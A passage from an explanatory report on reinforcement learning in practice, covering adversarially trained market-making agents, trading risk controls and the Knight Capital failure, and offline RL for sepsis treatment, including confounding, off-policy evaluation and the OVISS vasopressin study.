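The full adversary reduced the agent's average wealth by 3% and the standard deviation by 44%. Almost all the benefit came from control of the drift. The adversary learned to push the price down whenever the agent held stock and up whenever the agent had sold short. In a market with no drift, a risk-neutral agent loses nothing on average by holding inventory, so it has no reason to avoid it. Against the adversary, an agent with an inventory of 5 loses 25 per unit of time. An adversary that controlled only order arrivals or only $k$ reduced the number of trades and did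 not teach the agent anything about risk.

The last row of the table weakens the case for adversarial training, because a plain inventory penalty in the fixed market produced nearly as high a Sharpe ratio without an adversary. With an adversary, though, nobody has to choose the size of the penalty, and the agent's average spread was narrower, at 1.44 compared with 1.60 under the penalty. Spooner and Savani also report that agents trained against an adversary that controlled the drift did better than the others in random and hostile test markets.

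None of this guarantees that the agent will perform well in live trading. Spooner and Savani proved that a simplified one-step version of the game has an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy. For the full game, they tested for an equilibrium by retraining each agent against a frozen copy of the other, and neither changed its policy. Even a perfect equilibrium would protect the agent only against conditions the adversary could create. Volatility stayed at 2 throughout, so the agent never trained on the doubling in the earlier example.

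### Agents that can refuse to quote

A firm that expects to lose money can also stop quoting. Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2023), in *Robust Market Making*, tested whether an agent benefits from this option. They first trained an adversary, then an agent that always quoted. Another agent decided at each step whether to use those quotes, and a second version of it could also quote only a bid or only an ask.

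The option of not quoting made almost no difference. For risk-neutral agents trained against the full adversary and tested in the fixed market, the Sharpe ratio was 16.54 when quoting was compulsory, 16.61 when agents could refuse to quote, and 16.64 when they could also quote on one side only. Even the agent with the most freedom quoted both prices 99.6% of the time, well above the 90% of trading time that the London Stock Exchange requires of registered market makers and the 50% required at Deutsche Börse.

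Refusing to quote might still be useful in other conditions. The agents traded one unit at a time in a market with no drift and constant volatility, so they had little reason to refuse. They could see only the time and their own inventory, so they could not have used other traders' orders to recognise a dangerous market.

Wang and colleagues' results also differ from those of Spooner and Savani on how much an adversary adds over simply varying the training markets, which matters to developers. In Wang and colleagues' results, training in random markets raised the Sharpe ratio from 5.93 with fixed-market training to 14.79, close to the 16.54 from adversarial training. Average wealth fell from 66.8 with fixed-market training to 61.0 with random markets and 57.7 with the adversary. The two groups used different learning algorithms, which may explain why their results differ.

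Yang and Xu's results from September 2026 add to the doubt. Their markets include price impact and clustered orders, in which one trade makes others more likely. Their adversary controls both, and their agent has a network with a memory of the last 40 steps. They measured the average return in the worst 10% of runs, in 19 test markets. Three of those markets give an idea of the results:

| Training | Standard market | Clustered orders | Rising price, few trades, strong impact |
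|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed market | 3.9 | 7.4 | −4.9 |
| Random markets | 9.4 | 15.2 | −1.4 |
| Spooner and Savani's adversary | 8.2 | 15.1 | 4.5 |
| Yang and Xu's adversary, with memory | 14.6 | 24.5 | 10.7 |

The older adversary beat random training only in the harshest of these three markets. The new method beat both, but it differs from random training in both its memory and its adversary, so the adversary may not account for all of the improvement.

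The agents also seem undertrained. The agent trained in the standard market should have done well there, but its average final wealth was 15, compared with 27 for the new method. Spooner and Savani trained their agents for a million episodes, and those agents earned about 67 in what appears to be the same market. Yang and Xu stopped training after 800,000 steps. Some of the difference between the methods could therefore reflect how fast each one learns rather than how robust it eventually becomes.

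### Moving a policy between simulated markets

Fernández Vicente (2025), in *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral dissertation, tested transfer directly. The experiments used ABIDES, a simulator with more than 100 automated traders, and a DQN agent that chose among 605 combinations of bid, ask and how much inventory to sell off. Fernández Vicente trained one policy with no learning rivals and another among learning rivals, froze both, and put them in a new market with an agent that was learning from scratch. The results over 250 simulated sessions, in thousands of dollars, were:

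| Policy | Average | Best | Worst | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without learning rivals, then frozen | 780 | 10,447 | −8,187 | 1,442 |
| Trained among learning rivals, then frozen | 165 | 5,268 | −3,622 | 742 |
| Learning from scratch | 121 | 877 | −76 | 138 |

Transfer greatly increased average profit, but the best transferred policy's worst result was a loss of $8.2 million, more than 100 times the worst loss of the agent that started from nothing. A loss that large would bankrupt a firm with $5 million in capital, even if the policy was profitable on average. One likely cause is that the reward had no inventory penalty, and Fernández Vicente chose which version of the network to transfer by its average reward alone. The three agents also competed for the same customers, so the newcomer's profits were probably lower than in a market without the other two.

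The dissertation goes on to test what happens when a market keeps changing. The number of learning rivals switched among 0, 1, 5 and 7 over eight periods, and each method's average reward was as follows:

| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Frozen policy, trained with no learning rivals | 3,240 |
| Same policy, retrained continuously at a high learning rate | 1,923 |
| Same policy, retrained at a lower rate | 3,432 |
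| Retrained with a penalty on changing important weights | 3,823 |
| Same penalty, plus exploration after each market change | 1,421 |
| Random switching among four policies | 4,170 |
| Switching that favours policies doing well | 4,747 |
| The right policy in every period | 5,254 |

Continuous learning at the higher rate was worse than not learning at all, because the network lost what it had learned earlier. The agent explored by taking random actions in 30 of the 80 sessions in each period. This lost money, and its policy was not much better afterwards.

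The method that worked best keeps a library of four policies. It tries each in turn at regular intervals and gives more trading time to those that have recently earned the most. Switching among the four at random achieved 62% of the improvement over the frozen policy, so most of the improvement came from having four policies to rotate. However, Fernández Vicente had trained the policies in the same four markets used in the test. A real market can change into one that none of them was trained for, and the regular trials would then mean trading real money on four unsuitable policies.

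### Evidence from live trading

All of these results, including those from 2026, come from simulations. No trading firm appears to have published results from an RL agent that sets quotes in a live market. The closest evidence comes from the Dutch financial markets regulator, AFM, which surveyed and interviewed a sample of high-frequency trading firms in 2022. Most were market makers or firms that exploit price differences. AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* reports widespread use of machine learning to predict prices, but no use of RL to choose actions. Some firms said they might use RL for this in the near future.

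That may since have happened. AFM's *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026), a survey of 323 institutions, found that firms trading with their own money use AI to forecast prices and optimise trading strategies, which could include RL. Trading firms also have good reason to keep a profitable method secret, so their public silence is weak evidence that none of them uses RL. The silence means outsiders have nothing like Waymo's crash statistics for judging whether these agents are safe.

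### Limits that do not depend on the policy

The harm in market making is mostly financial, and a firm can cap much of it without understanding the policy. If the agent may hold at most 100 shares and the price is 50, it cannot lose more than 5,000 on that holding. Calculating this limit requires neither a Lipschitz constant nor a model of the market. However, a short position can lose without limit if the price keeps rising, and an agent can stay within its position limit while losing a little on thousands of trades. Firms therefore also limit total losses and install a kill switch, which cancels outstanding orders and stops new ones.

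Simple caps prevent less harm in driving and health care than in market making. A car that never exceeds 20 miles per hour can still kill a pedestrian, and a permitted dose can still harm a particular patient. Shutting down is also safer in a market, although a firm that stops quoting still has inventory to sell. A car that stops on a freeway or a patient whose treatment stops may be in immediate danger.

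The losses can spread to other traders, however. An agent that trades heavily moves prices for everyone else, and if many agents respond to the same signal by withdrawing, other traders may find nobody to trade with. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) warns of feedback loops in which models that share data and goals amplify one another's behaviour. A firm's own position limit does little to prevent these loops. Trading venues in the European Union must also have circuit breakers, which pause or restrict trading when prices move unexpectedly, as AFM's *Algorithmic trading* explains.

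Since 2011, Rule 15c3-5 has required brokers in the United States with direct access to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and to block erroneous or duplicate orders. A broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order against a firm that broke the rule, describes these requirements.

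The European counterpart is Delegated Regulation 2017/589, usually called RTS 6. It requires checks on orders before they reach the market, a way to cancel all of a firm's outstanding orders at once, and a yearly self-assessment. It does not mention AI, but a February briefing from the EU's markets regulator covers AI in algorithmic trading (ESMA, 2026). The briefing is not binding, according to the law firm Macfarlanes (*Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing*).

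Under ESMA's briefing, as summarised in Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, firms should manage the risk that a series of small changes adds up to a material change in a model's output that nobody has tested. This applies directly to RL agents that keep learning, because an agent that updates itself after every session produces such a series.

### Knight Capital

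Limits work only if they are connected to the trading system. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million because of a software error that involved no learning algorithm. Knight had accidentally reactivated old code that it had left in place.

The code, called Power Peg, broke large customer orders into smaller ones and stopped once it had filled the original order. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005, engineers moved the part that counted how many shares had already traded and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012, Knight prepared new software to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched the old code on. A technician failed to copy the new software to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

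When the market opened, the flag on that server started Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete. It turned 212 customer orders into millions of market orders in 45 minutes and traded 397 million shares. During that time, Knight's engineers removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made things worse because Power Peg was still on those servers too. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of some stocks and owing $3.15 billion of others.

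Knight had set a maximum position of $2 million for the account that collected the unwanted shares, but nothing automatically stopped orders when the account exceeded it. Staff had to watch a screen that did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions, and at that rate a $2 million position would have lost about $140,000. The case supports hard limits over human monitoring, at least where the system acts faster than people can diagnose a fault.

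In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%. Some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges. SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

Ten months before the collapse, Knight had made a mistake closer to the problem of stale data. After a weekend test in October 2011, one of its market-making desks was still using the test data to quote prices when trading opened on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the desk's system to stop quoting after a trade and added a check of the test data to a list of procedures. But it did not consider whether its other systems could also send bad orders, and it still could not test whether any of them were relying on old data.

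## Clinical decision support: learning from patient records

Hospitals, like trading firms, have years of records that show only what followed the decisions people made. A trading firm can fill part of this gap by letting an agent trade small amounts. Letting an agent try out doses in a hospital would expose patients to risks that nobody could justify outside a formal trial, as *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) points out. Researchers therefore rely mostly on offline RL.

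Few of the resulting policies have guided patient care. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies published between 2016 and 2026. In 45, researchers tested their policies only on historical records, and in two they used a simulator. Only three included a human trial, and these covered type 2 diabetes, brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and incontinence after prostate surgery.

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is the field's usual test case. Zhao (2026) explains in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that this is because treatment is a series of decisions, the outcomes are serious, and large collections of records are available. Sepsis also shows why learning from records is hard, since the sickest patients get different treatment for reasons the records only partly capture.

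### What the records leave out

Offline learning avoids unsafe exploration, but it has two problems. One is poor coverage. Suppose a hospital has a million hourly records, 1 in 1,000 describes a patient in a certain severe state, and doctors give a certain drug in 1% of those cases. Only ten records then show the drug being given in that state. An estimate based on ten records can easily be much too high, and because the agent chooses the action with the highest estimated value, it may choose the drug because of that error.

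The other problem is confounding, which occurs when something that influenced the doctor's choice also influenced the outcome. Suppose a drug lowers the death rate for everyone, and doctors give it mainly to severe cases:

| Patients | Died with the drug | Died without it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 severe cases | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| 100 mild cases | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All 200 | 33 of 100 (33%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

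If the records include severity, the agent can compare equally sick patients and will recommend the drug. If the doctors judged severity but never recorded it, the agent can use only the bottom row, where the drug appears to nearly double the death rate. Adding more records of the same kind would not correct this error.

An agent that explored at random would not make this mistake, because it would assign the drug by chance. Random assignment is the simplest protection against confounding, and researchers lose it when they give up exploration.

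### Pessimistic value estimates

Many offline methods deal with poor coverage as Guo's pessimistic score does, by marking down uncertain actions. A simple version subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the number of examples $n$ grows:

$$\text{score} = \text{average outcome} - \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If $c$ is 1, a treatment that worked for all 4 patients who received it scores 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50, while one that worked for 280 of 400 patients scores higher, at 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65.

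A neural network has no simple count to use, so researchers apply the same caution in other ways. Batch-constrained Q-learning ignores any action if the probability that doctors would have taken it is below a threshold. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated values of actions that the records don't support. Implicit Q-learning avoids estimating the values of actions missing from the records.

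This caution means that the agent will pass over a better treatment for as long as doctors rarely use it. It also does not correct for confounding. In the table above, 100 patients took the drug and 100 did not, so the penalty is 0.1 for each group. The survival scores are then 0.57 with the drug and 0.72 without, and the agent still rejects a drug that saves lives. With 10,000 patients in each group, the penalty falls to 0.01 and the agent rejects the drug with even more apparent certainty. Zhao therefore treats an algorithm's caution as evidence about its statistical behaviour, not as proof of clinical safety.

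### Estimating the value of an untried policy

Before anyone follows a new policy, researchers can estimate how well it would do from records of what doctors did. This is off-policy evaluation, and a common method for it is importance sampling. It gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to resemble what the new policy would have chosen. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, use a version called weighted importance sampling, which in its basic form is

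$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of patient $i$, $G_i$ is that patient's total reward, and each fraction is the new policy's probability of taking the action recorded at time $t$ divided by the doctors' probability of taking it.

Suppose 100 patients each faced two decisions. Doctors gave a drug with probability 0.2 each time, and the new policy would give it with probability 0.8. Each dose multiplies a patient's importance weight by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each decision to withhold the drug multiplies it by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

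| Doses received | Patients | Survivors | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 16 | 64 |
| 1 | 32 | 24 | 1 | 32 |
| 0 | 64 | 56 | 0.0625 | 4 |

Under the doctors' treatment, 83% of the patients survived. The survivors' weights add up to 48 + 24 + 3.5 = 75.5 out of 100, so the estimated survival rate for the new policy is 75.5%, which is clearly worse. But if the one patient who died after two doses had lived, the estimate would have been 91.5%, which is clearly better. One patient can reverse the result because four patients account for 64% of the total weight.

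Researchers measure this fragility with the effective sample size:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the example it is about 9.5, so the 100 records provide roughly as much information as 9 or 10 patients treated under the new policy. Longer treatments lower this number further because the fractions for each dose are multiplied together. A patient who received ten doses in a row would have a weight of more than a million.

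Sun and Tang set aside 15% of their 18,377 records of intensive care stays, or about 2,760, for testing. They limited the largest weights, but the effective sample size for evaluating one policy that made hourly decisions was still only 48. Since 5.9% of the patients in these records died, 48 stays would include about three deaths.

Importance sampling also needs the probability that the doctors would choose each treatment, which researchers have to estimate from the same records. If the doctors reacted to something that nobody recorded, those probabilities are wrong and so are the weights.

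Another method, fitted Q-evaluation, trains a model to predict the policy's total reward. Its estimates vary less from sample to sample, but any error in the model carries over to them. Doubly robust methods combine the two approaches. Zhao recommends reporting at least two kinds of estimate where feasible, but warns that agreement between them is only a check, because they can share a false assumption.

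### Better than current practice, with a stated probability

Safe policy improvement turns such estimates into a guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy must do at least as well as current practice, sometimes with a small tolerance:

$$P\left(V_{\text{new}} \ge V_{\text{current}}\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

In medicine, current practice is a more realistic baseline than an agent that learns from scratch.

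A hospital can get the guarantee by adopting a new policy only if a cautious lower limit on its value is above the value of current practice. Suppose 83% of patients survive now and the estimate for the new policy is 86%. With an effective sample size of 100, the lower 95% limit is about 80%, so the hospital keeps its current practice. With 1,000, the limit is about 84%, so the hospital can switch. The limit reaches 83% at an effective sample size of about 360.

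Few sepsis policies would meet this standard. In Sun and Tang's study, the estimated survival rate for patients treated by doctors was 94.1%. They calculated a 95% confidence interval for each of 32 selected policies, and only three intervals lay entirely above the doctors' rate. With 32 policies, a few could do so by chance.

A second approach, baseline bootstrapping, builds the caution into learning. The agent copies the doctors' behaviour for any action with too few examples and can improve on the rest. If the minimum were 50 examples, the agent would choose the drug with ten examples 1% of the time in that state, as the doctors did.

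Neither approach removes confounding. In the table of severe and mild cases, 25.5% of all patients died under the doctors' policy. An agent without data on severity would estimate that 18% would die if nobody took the drug, when the true figure is 30%. Given enough records, a test for safe improvement would approve, with high confidence, a policy of never giving the drug. Zhao notes that the guarantees depend on the chosen state, cost and model of uncertainty, and here the state is wrong because it omits severity.

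The guarantee also covers only the average patient. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which four patients can have surgery or medication at each of two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the surgical decisions leave a patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and lowers the rate of harm from a half to a quarter. A doctor might well prefer the second policy. To find it from records, researchers have to assume that there are no unmeasured confounders. They also have to guess how closely each patient's outcomes under the two treatments are related, because records cannot show this.

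### A rule for starting vasopressin

In septic shock, sepsis causes dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors first give norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, and may then add a second one, vasopressin, but guidelines give little help on when to add it. In the OVISS study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used offline RL to learn a rule for this decision from the records of 14,453 patients at 232 American hospitals.

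The researchers derived the rule for starting vasopressin from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. Every hour, for up to 120 hours, the agent chose whether to start the drug. Its reward combined survival in hospital with blood pressure, the norepinephrine dose, a score for organ failure, and lactate, a blood marker that tends to rise in shock. The researchers then tested the rule on another 628 patients from the same hospitals and on 10,217 patients in three other datasets, from Boston, western Pennsylvania and hospitals across the country.

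In the three outside datasets, the rule advised vasopressin for far more patients than doctors had given it to, and at lower doses of norepinephrine:

| | Doctors | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median hours from onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Median norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The rule's estimated reward, calculated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than that of the doctors' decisions (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In a separate analysis, Kalimouttou and colleagues compared hours when the doctors' action matched the rule with hours when it did not, adjusting for the patients' recorded condition. The odds of death were 19% lower when care matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The odds of needing a kidney machine were about half as high, while the odds of needing a ventilator did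 not differ.

The study has several strengths. A rule learned in California did well in records from other places, where practice was quite different. Doctors in Pennsylvania, for example, typically started vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.6, compared with 0.14 in California. Three simple rules, such as starting when lactate exceeds 4, did worse than the doctors' usual practice, so following just any rule does not explain the finding. The researchers also ran two checks in which they expected no effect, and found none.

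None of this proves that the rule saves lives, because nobody assigned patients to be treated according to it. Doctors' choices may have matched the rule more often for patients who were already more likely to survive. The model did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control, either of which could affect both the treatment and the outcome.

Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated how strong such a hidden factor would need to be to explain away the whole result. Their E-value of 1.46 means it would need to be linked to both the treatment match and death by a risk ratio of at least 1.46, which is a moderate link. The same formula gives about 1.27 for the upper confidence limit of 0.91, so a weaker factor could make the result statistically inconclusive.

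Much of what the rule recommends is also untested. Doctors gave vasopressin to 2,362 of the patients for whom the rule advised it, but only 338 of them (14%) started it in the hour the rule advised. Most of the additional patients the rule would treat never received the drug.

The result also depended on design choices. It lost statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour steps or weighted every part of the reward equally. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 moved the odds ratio to 0.91 (confidence interval 0.79 to 1.11).

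A later analysis, *Timing of Vasopressin Initiation and In-Hospital Mortality in Norepinephrine-Defined Shock* (2026), examined the question without RL. It emulated a target trial, which means describing the randomised trial one would like to run and applying its rules to existing records. It compared patients who started vasopressin within 6 hours of the onset of shock with those who started between 6 and 24 hours. Patients in the later group must have survived for 6 hours, which would make late treatment look safer than it is. The analysis limited this bias by starting the comparison at the 6-hour mark for both groups.

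Early treatment was associated with lower odds of death in both datasets, with odds ratios of 0.69 and 0.81. This agrees with the rule's preference for starting early, but the support is weaker than it seems because both datasets were among the four in OVISS. The two studies therefore share many of the same kinds of records and possibly the same hidden factors. The analysis also excluded everyone who did not start vasopressin within 24 hours, so it provides no evidence on whether 87% of patients should get the drug.

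Only randomised trials can settle the matter. In March 2025, Kalimouttou and colleagues wrote that no such trial had identified the best way to use vasopressin, including the norepinephrine dose at which to start it. In VASST, an older trial, the drug appeared to help more in less severe shock, but the statistical evidence for that difference was weak. Kalimouttou's team called for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

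### Borrowing records from other patients

A hospital with few records can add records from elsewhere, but this risks the negative transfer described in the two-clinic example. *Transfer Q-learning for finite-horizon Markov decision processes* (Chen, Li and Jordan, 2025) limits that risk by first pooling the source data and then correcting the result with data from the target.

Their method works backward from the last decision. At each stage it needs a learning target for every source record, and the obvious choice would use the source's own Q-values for what happens next. Those values include every later difference between the two tasks, so errors would build up from stage to stage. Chen and colleagues instead keep the source patient's reward and next state, but value that state with the target's Q-values:

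$$y = r_{\text{source}} + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q_{\text{target}}(s'_{\text{source}}, a')$$

The method then fits one model to all the source records. Finally, it uses the target's records to estimate a correction to that model, with a penalty that keeps the correction small unless the data clearly support a larger one.

The theory assumes that Q-values are linear in $p$ known features, of which only $s$ matter. With $N$ patients from the sources and $n$ from the target, the squared error at each stage is, up to constants, at most

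$$\text{error from the next stage} + \frac{s \log p}{N} + h\sqrt{\frac{\log p}{n}}$$

Here $h$ limits how much the rewards differ between the tasks. Without transfer, the last two terms become $s \log p / n$. Transfer therefore uses the large source sample to learn what the tasks have in common, and needs the small target sample only to learn the difference.

Suppose there are 100 features, of which 10 matter, with 500 target patients and 50,000 source patients. Leaving out the error from the next stage, the bound without transfer is 0.092. With transfer, it falls to 0.011 if $h = 0.1$ but rises slightly to 0.097 if $h = 1$. Transfer stops improving the bound at about $h = 0.95$, and a hospital does not know $h$ in advance. The correction step therefore reduces the risk of negative transfer but does not rule it out. Chen and colleagues leave screening out unsuitable sources to future work,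 and Guo's source selection is one attempt at it.

In simulations with very similar tasks and 30 target patients, the method without transfer chose the best action 56% of the time. Adding 40 source patients raised this to 97%. Chen and colleagues also prove that an agent that does explore needs a much shorter exploration phase when it has enough similar source data. In a clinic, fewer patients would then receive treatments chosen at random.

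The guarantee covers differences in reward but not substantial differences in how patients respond to treatment, which may matter more when a policy moves between hospitals. The earlier *Counterfactually Guided Policy Transfer in Clinical Settings* (Killian, Ghassemi and Joshi, 2020) addressed one cause of such differences, which is that a new clinic's mix of patients is unknown and may, for example, include a larger share with diabetes. Its method blends the two clinics' transition probabilities and keeps the new policy close to the old one. It improved performance by up to three times, but only on simulated patients.

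In their medical experiment, Chen and colleagues used records from women to help an agent learn to treat men, drawing on 20,943 sepsis admissions at a single Boston hospital. The agent chose among nine combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs every four hours. Even in a dataset of this size, one combination had only 19 examples among the men at the first step, which shows why borrowing data from women is attractive.

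The estimated value of the best policy was higher with transfer than without, but this is weak evidence of better treatment. Each estimate is the method's own prediction of how well its policy would do, so a method that overestimates its Q-values would also produce a high estimate. The researchers did not measure patient outcomes under the new policy, and they say that a rigorous medical analysis was beyond the paper's scope.

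### How the time step changes what an agent learns

A standard MDP has regular steps, but doctors and nurses act at irregular times. Researchers usually divide each stay into equal windows and average the data within each one. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 used data processed this way. In sepsis research, four-hour windows became standard after an influential 2018 study.

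Averaging can reverse cause and effect. Suppose a nurse measures high blood sugar at 9:50 and raises the insulin dose at 10:04, and both events fall in the window from 8:00 to 12:00. If the agent pairs each action with measurements from the window before, insulin appears to raise blood sugar, because the dose increase seems to come after normal readings and before the high one.

Frost and colleagues looked for this pattern in the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin drips. They found about 41,000 cases in which a nurse or doctor adjusted insulin after an abnormal reading, typically within 15 minutes. Even with one-hour windows, averaging reversed the apparent order of the reading and the adjustment in more than 70% of these cases, and longer windows reversed it in more. Pairing each action with measurements from its own window doesn't solve the problem, because some of those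 measurements come after the action and reflect its effect. They credit this point to *Off by a beat*, a May 2026 study of misaligned sepsis data.

To measure how much damage this does, the researchers ran a simulated trial with 30 virtual diabetes patients. A trained agent stood in for a competent doctor and adjusted insulin at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours. The researchers then trained new agents on its records, either with the original timing or after averaging, and tested them on virtual patients who were not in the training records.

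Agents that learned from four-hour averages did worse than the simulated doctor and up to 60% worse than agents that learned from the original records. Off-policy evaluation on the averaged data predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the doctor's for agents that at best matched the doctor. Its predictions were fairly accurate on data with the original timing.

The remedy is to keep the real intervals between decisions and discount by elapsed time. If the discount factor is 0.99 per ten minutes and the next decision comes an hour later, the agent multiplies the value of what follows by $0.99^6$, or about 0.94.

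The size of the effect in real hospitals is uncertain. The simulated doctor acted at random times, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse. The virtual patients were also simpler than real ones, and the records included all the information the simulated doctor had. The accurate predictions with original timing therefore show that off-policy evaluation can work when there is no confounding, but hospital records are rarely free of it.

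Sun and Tang compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on real sepsis records. They tested each policy on data divided at its own step length and at the others. The table shows the estimated survival rate (%) for the more stable of their two groups of policies, with the effective sample size in brackets. They selected a separate policy for each cell.

| Step used in learning | Tested at 1 hour | Tested at 4 hours | Tested at 8 hours |
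|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (48) | 94.9 (163) | 94.1 (341) |
| 2 hours | 96.3 (47) | 94.9 (163) | 94.1 (327) |
| 4 hours | 97.6 (26) | 94.9 (162) | 92.7 (311) |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (50) | 94.4 (144) | 94.1 (306) |

Sun and Tang conclude that policies learned at one or two hours were the most stable and performed best overall, but the differences are small and most of the confidence intervals overlap. Their results show more clearly that survival estimates based on small effective samples can be misleading. The highest reported estimate, 97.6%, had the smallest effective sample size. Across all the policies they considered, estimated survival was close to 100% when the effective sample size was very small and fell as it grew. When about 6% of patients die, a sample of ten has a better than even chance of containing no deaths, so a developer who picks the policy with the highest estimate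 will tend to pick one supported by little evidence.

### Where agents can explore on patients

Some health decisions carry so little risk that an agent can experiment freely. If a phone app that encourages people to walk sends a message at a bad moment, the user will ignore it, so irreversible harm is unlikely.

Researchers use this freedom in micro-randomised trials, which randomise each participant's treatment at every decision point instead of only once, as a conventional trial does. If an app decides at random five times a day whether to send each user a message, it makes 10,500 random decisions for 50 users in six weeks. Zhao credits HeartSteps, a series of studies on physical activity, with helping to establish the method.

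Random assignment solves both problems of offline learning. The researchers choose the probability of each action, so every action they care about gets enough examples. They also know these probabilities exactly, and a doctor's hidden judgement cannot influence who gets a message. Importance weights based on these probabilities are therefore correct, though they can still vary a great deal over a long series of decisions.

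A weakness of these trials is that the reward is often a short-term response, such as the number of steps someone takes after a message, which may not lead to better health. People also get used to messages or tired of them. If someone stops responding, the agent may record a neutral result when the person has given up on the app.

The records used in sepsis research, by contrast, show whether patients survived, which is the outcome that matters, but clinicians did not assign the treatments at random.

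### What must be shown before a policy guides treatment

Zhao's evidence ladder sets out six kinds of evidence that a policy needs, each building on the ones before. The OVISS rule illustrates how far a strong study can climb:

| Step | Question | The OVISS rule in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the task reflect real care? | Covers when to start vasopressin, but not the dose or when to stop |
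| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Source of infection and its control missing |
| Estimation | Does the policy seem to improve outcomes? | Yes, by two methods |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Across hospitals, yes; with two-hour steps, no |
| Prospective study | Does it help in actual use? | Not tested |
| Monitoring | Does the benefit last? | Not reached |

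A prospective study can begin with a silent trial, which poses no risk to patients because no doctor sees the software's recommendations. Researchers check whether the recommendations arrive in time and make sense. Limited use under supervision can follow, and then a randomised trial.

Such a trial is feasible for septic shock. About 40% of the patients in OVISS died. If an odds ratio of 0.81 applied to a whole hospital stay, mortality would fall to about 35%, and a trial with about 2,900 patients would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because deaths are far more common in septic shock than on the road, thorough testing is a realistic alternative to a theorem. Detecting rare side effects would still take far more patients.

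The trial would test the rule together with the people who use it. Doctors may accept, change or ignore a recommendation, and may stop reading alerts if they receive too many. If they followed the rule only half the time, the benefit might be half as large, and the trial would need about four times as many patients. Doctors may also trust the software too much, and their review would then protect patients less than it appears to. Zhao therefore asks researchers to record how often doctors overrule a policy and what happens when they do.

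Zhao warns that a treatment policy validated in one hospital may fail in another because staff document care differently or the wards have fewer nurses. A rule that relies on hourly lactate readings, for example, may work badly where the laboratory reports them twice a day. Records also provide less evidence about policies that depart further from past practice, such as a rule that raises the use of a drug from 31% of patients to 87%.

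Conditions can also change within one hospital. The hospital might get a proof that covers large shifts in its patients' ages and then replace its record system, a change the proof doesn't cover. Zhao therefore wants monitoring to continue for as long as a policy is in use, with a plan to review or withdraw the policy when patients, staffing or standards of care change.
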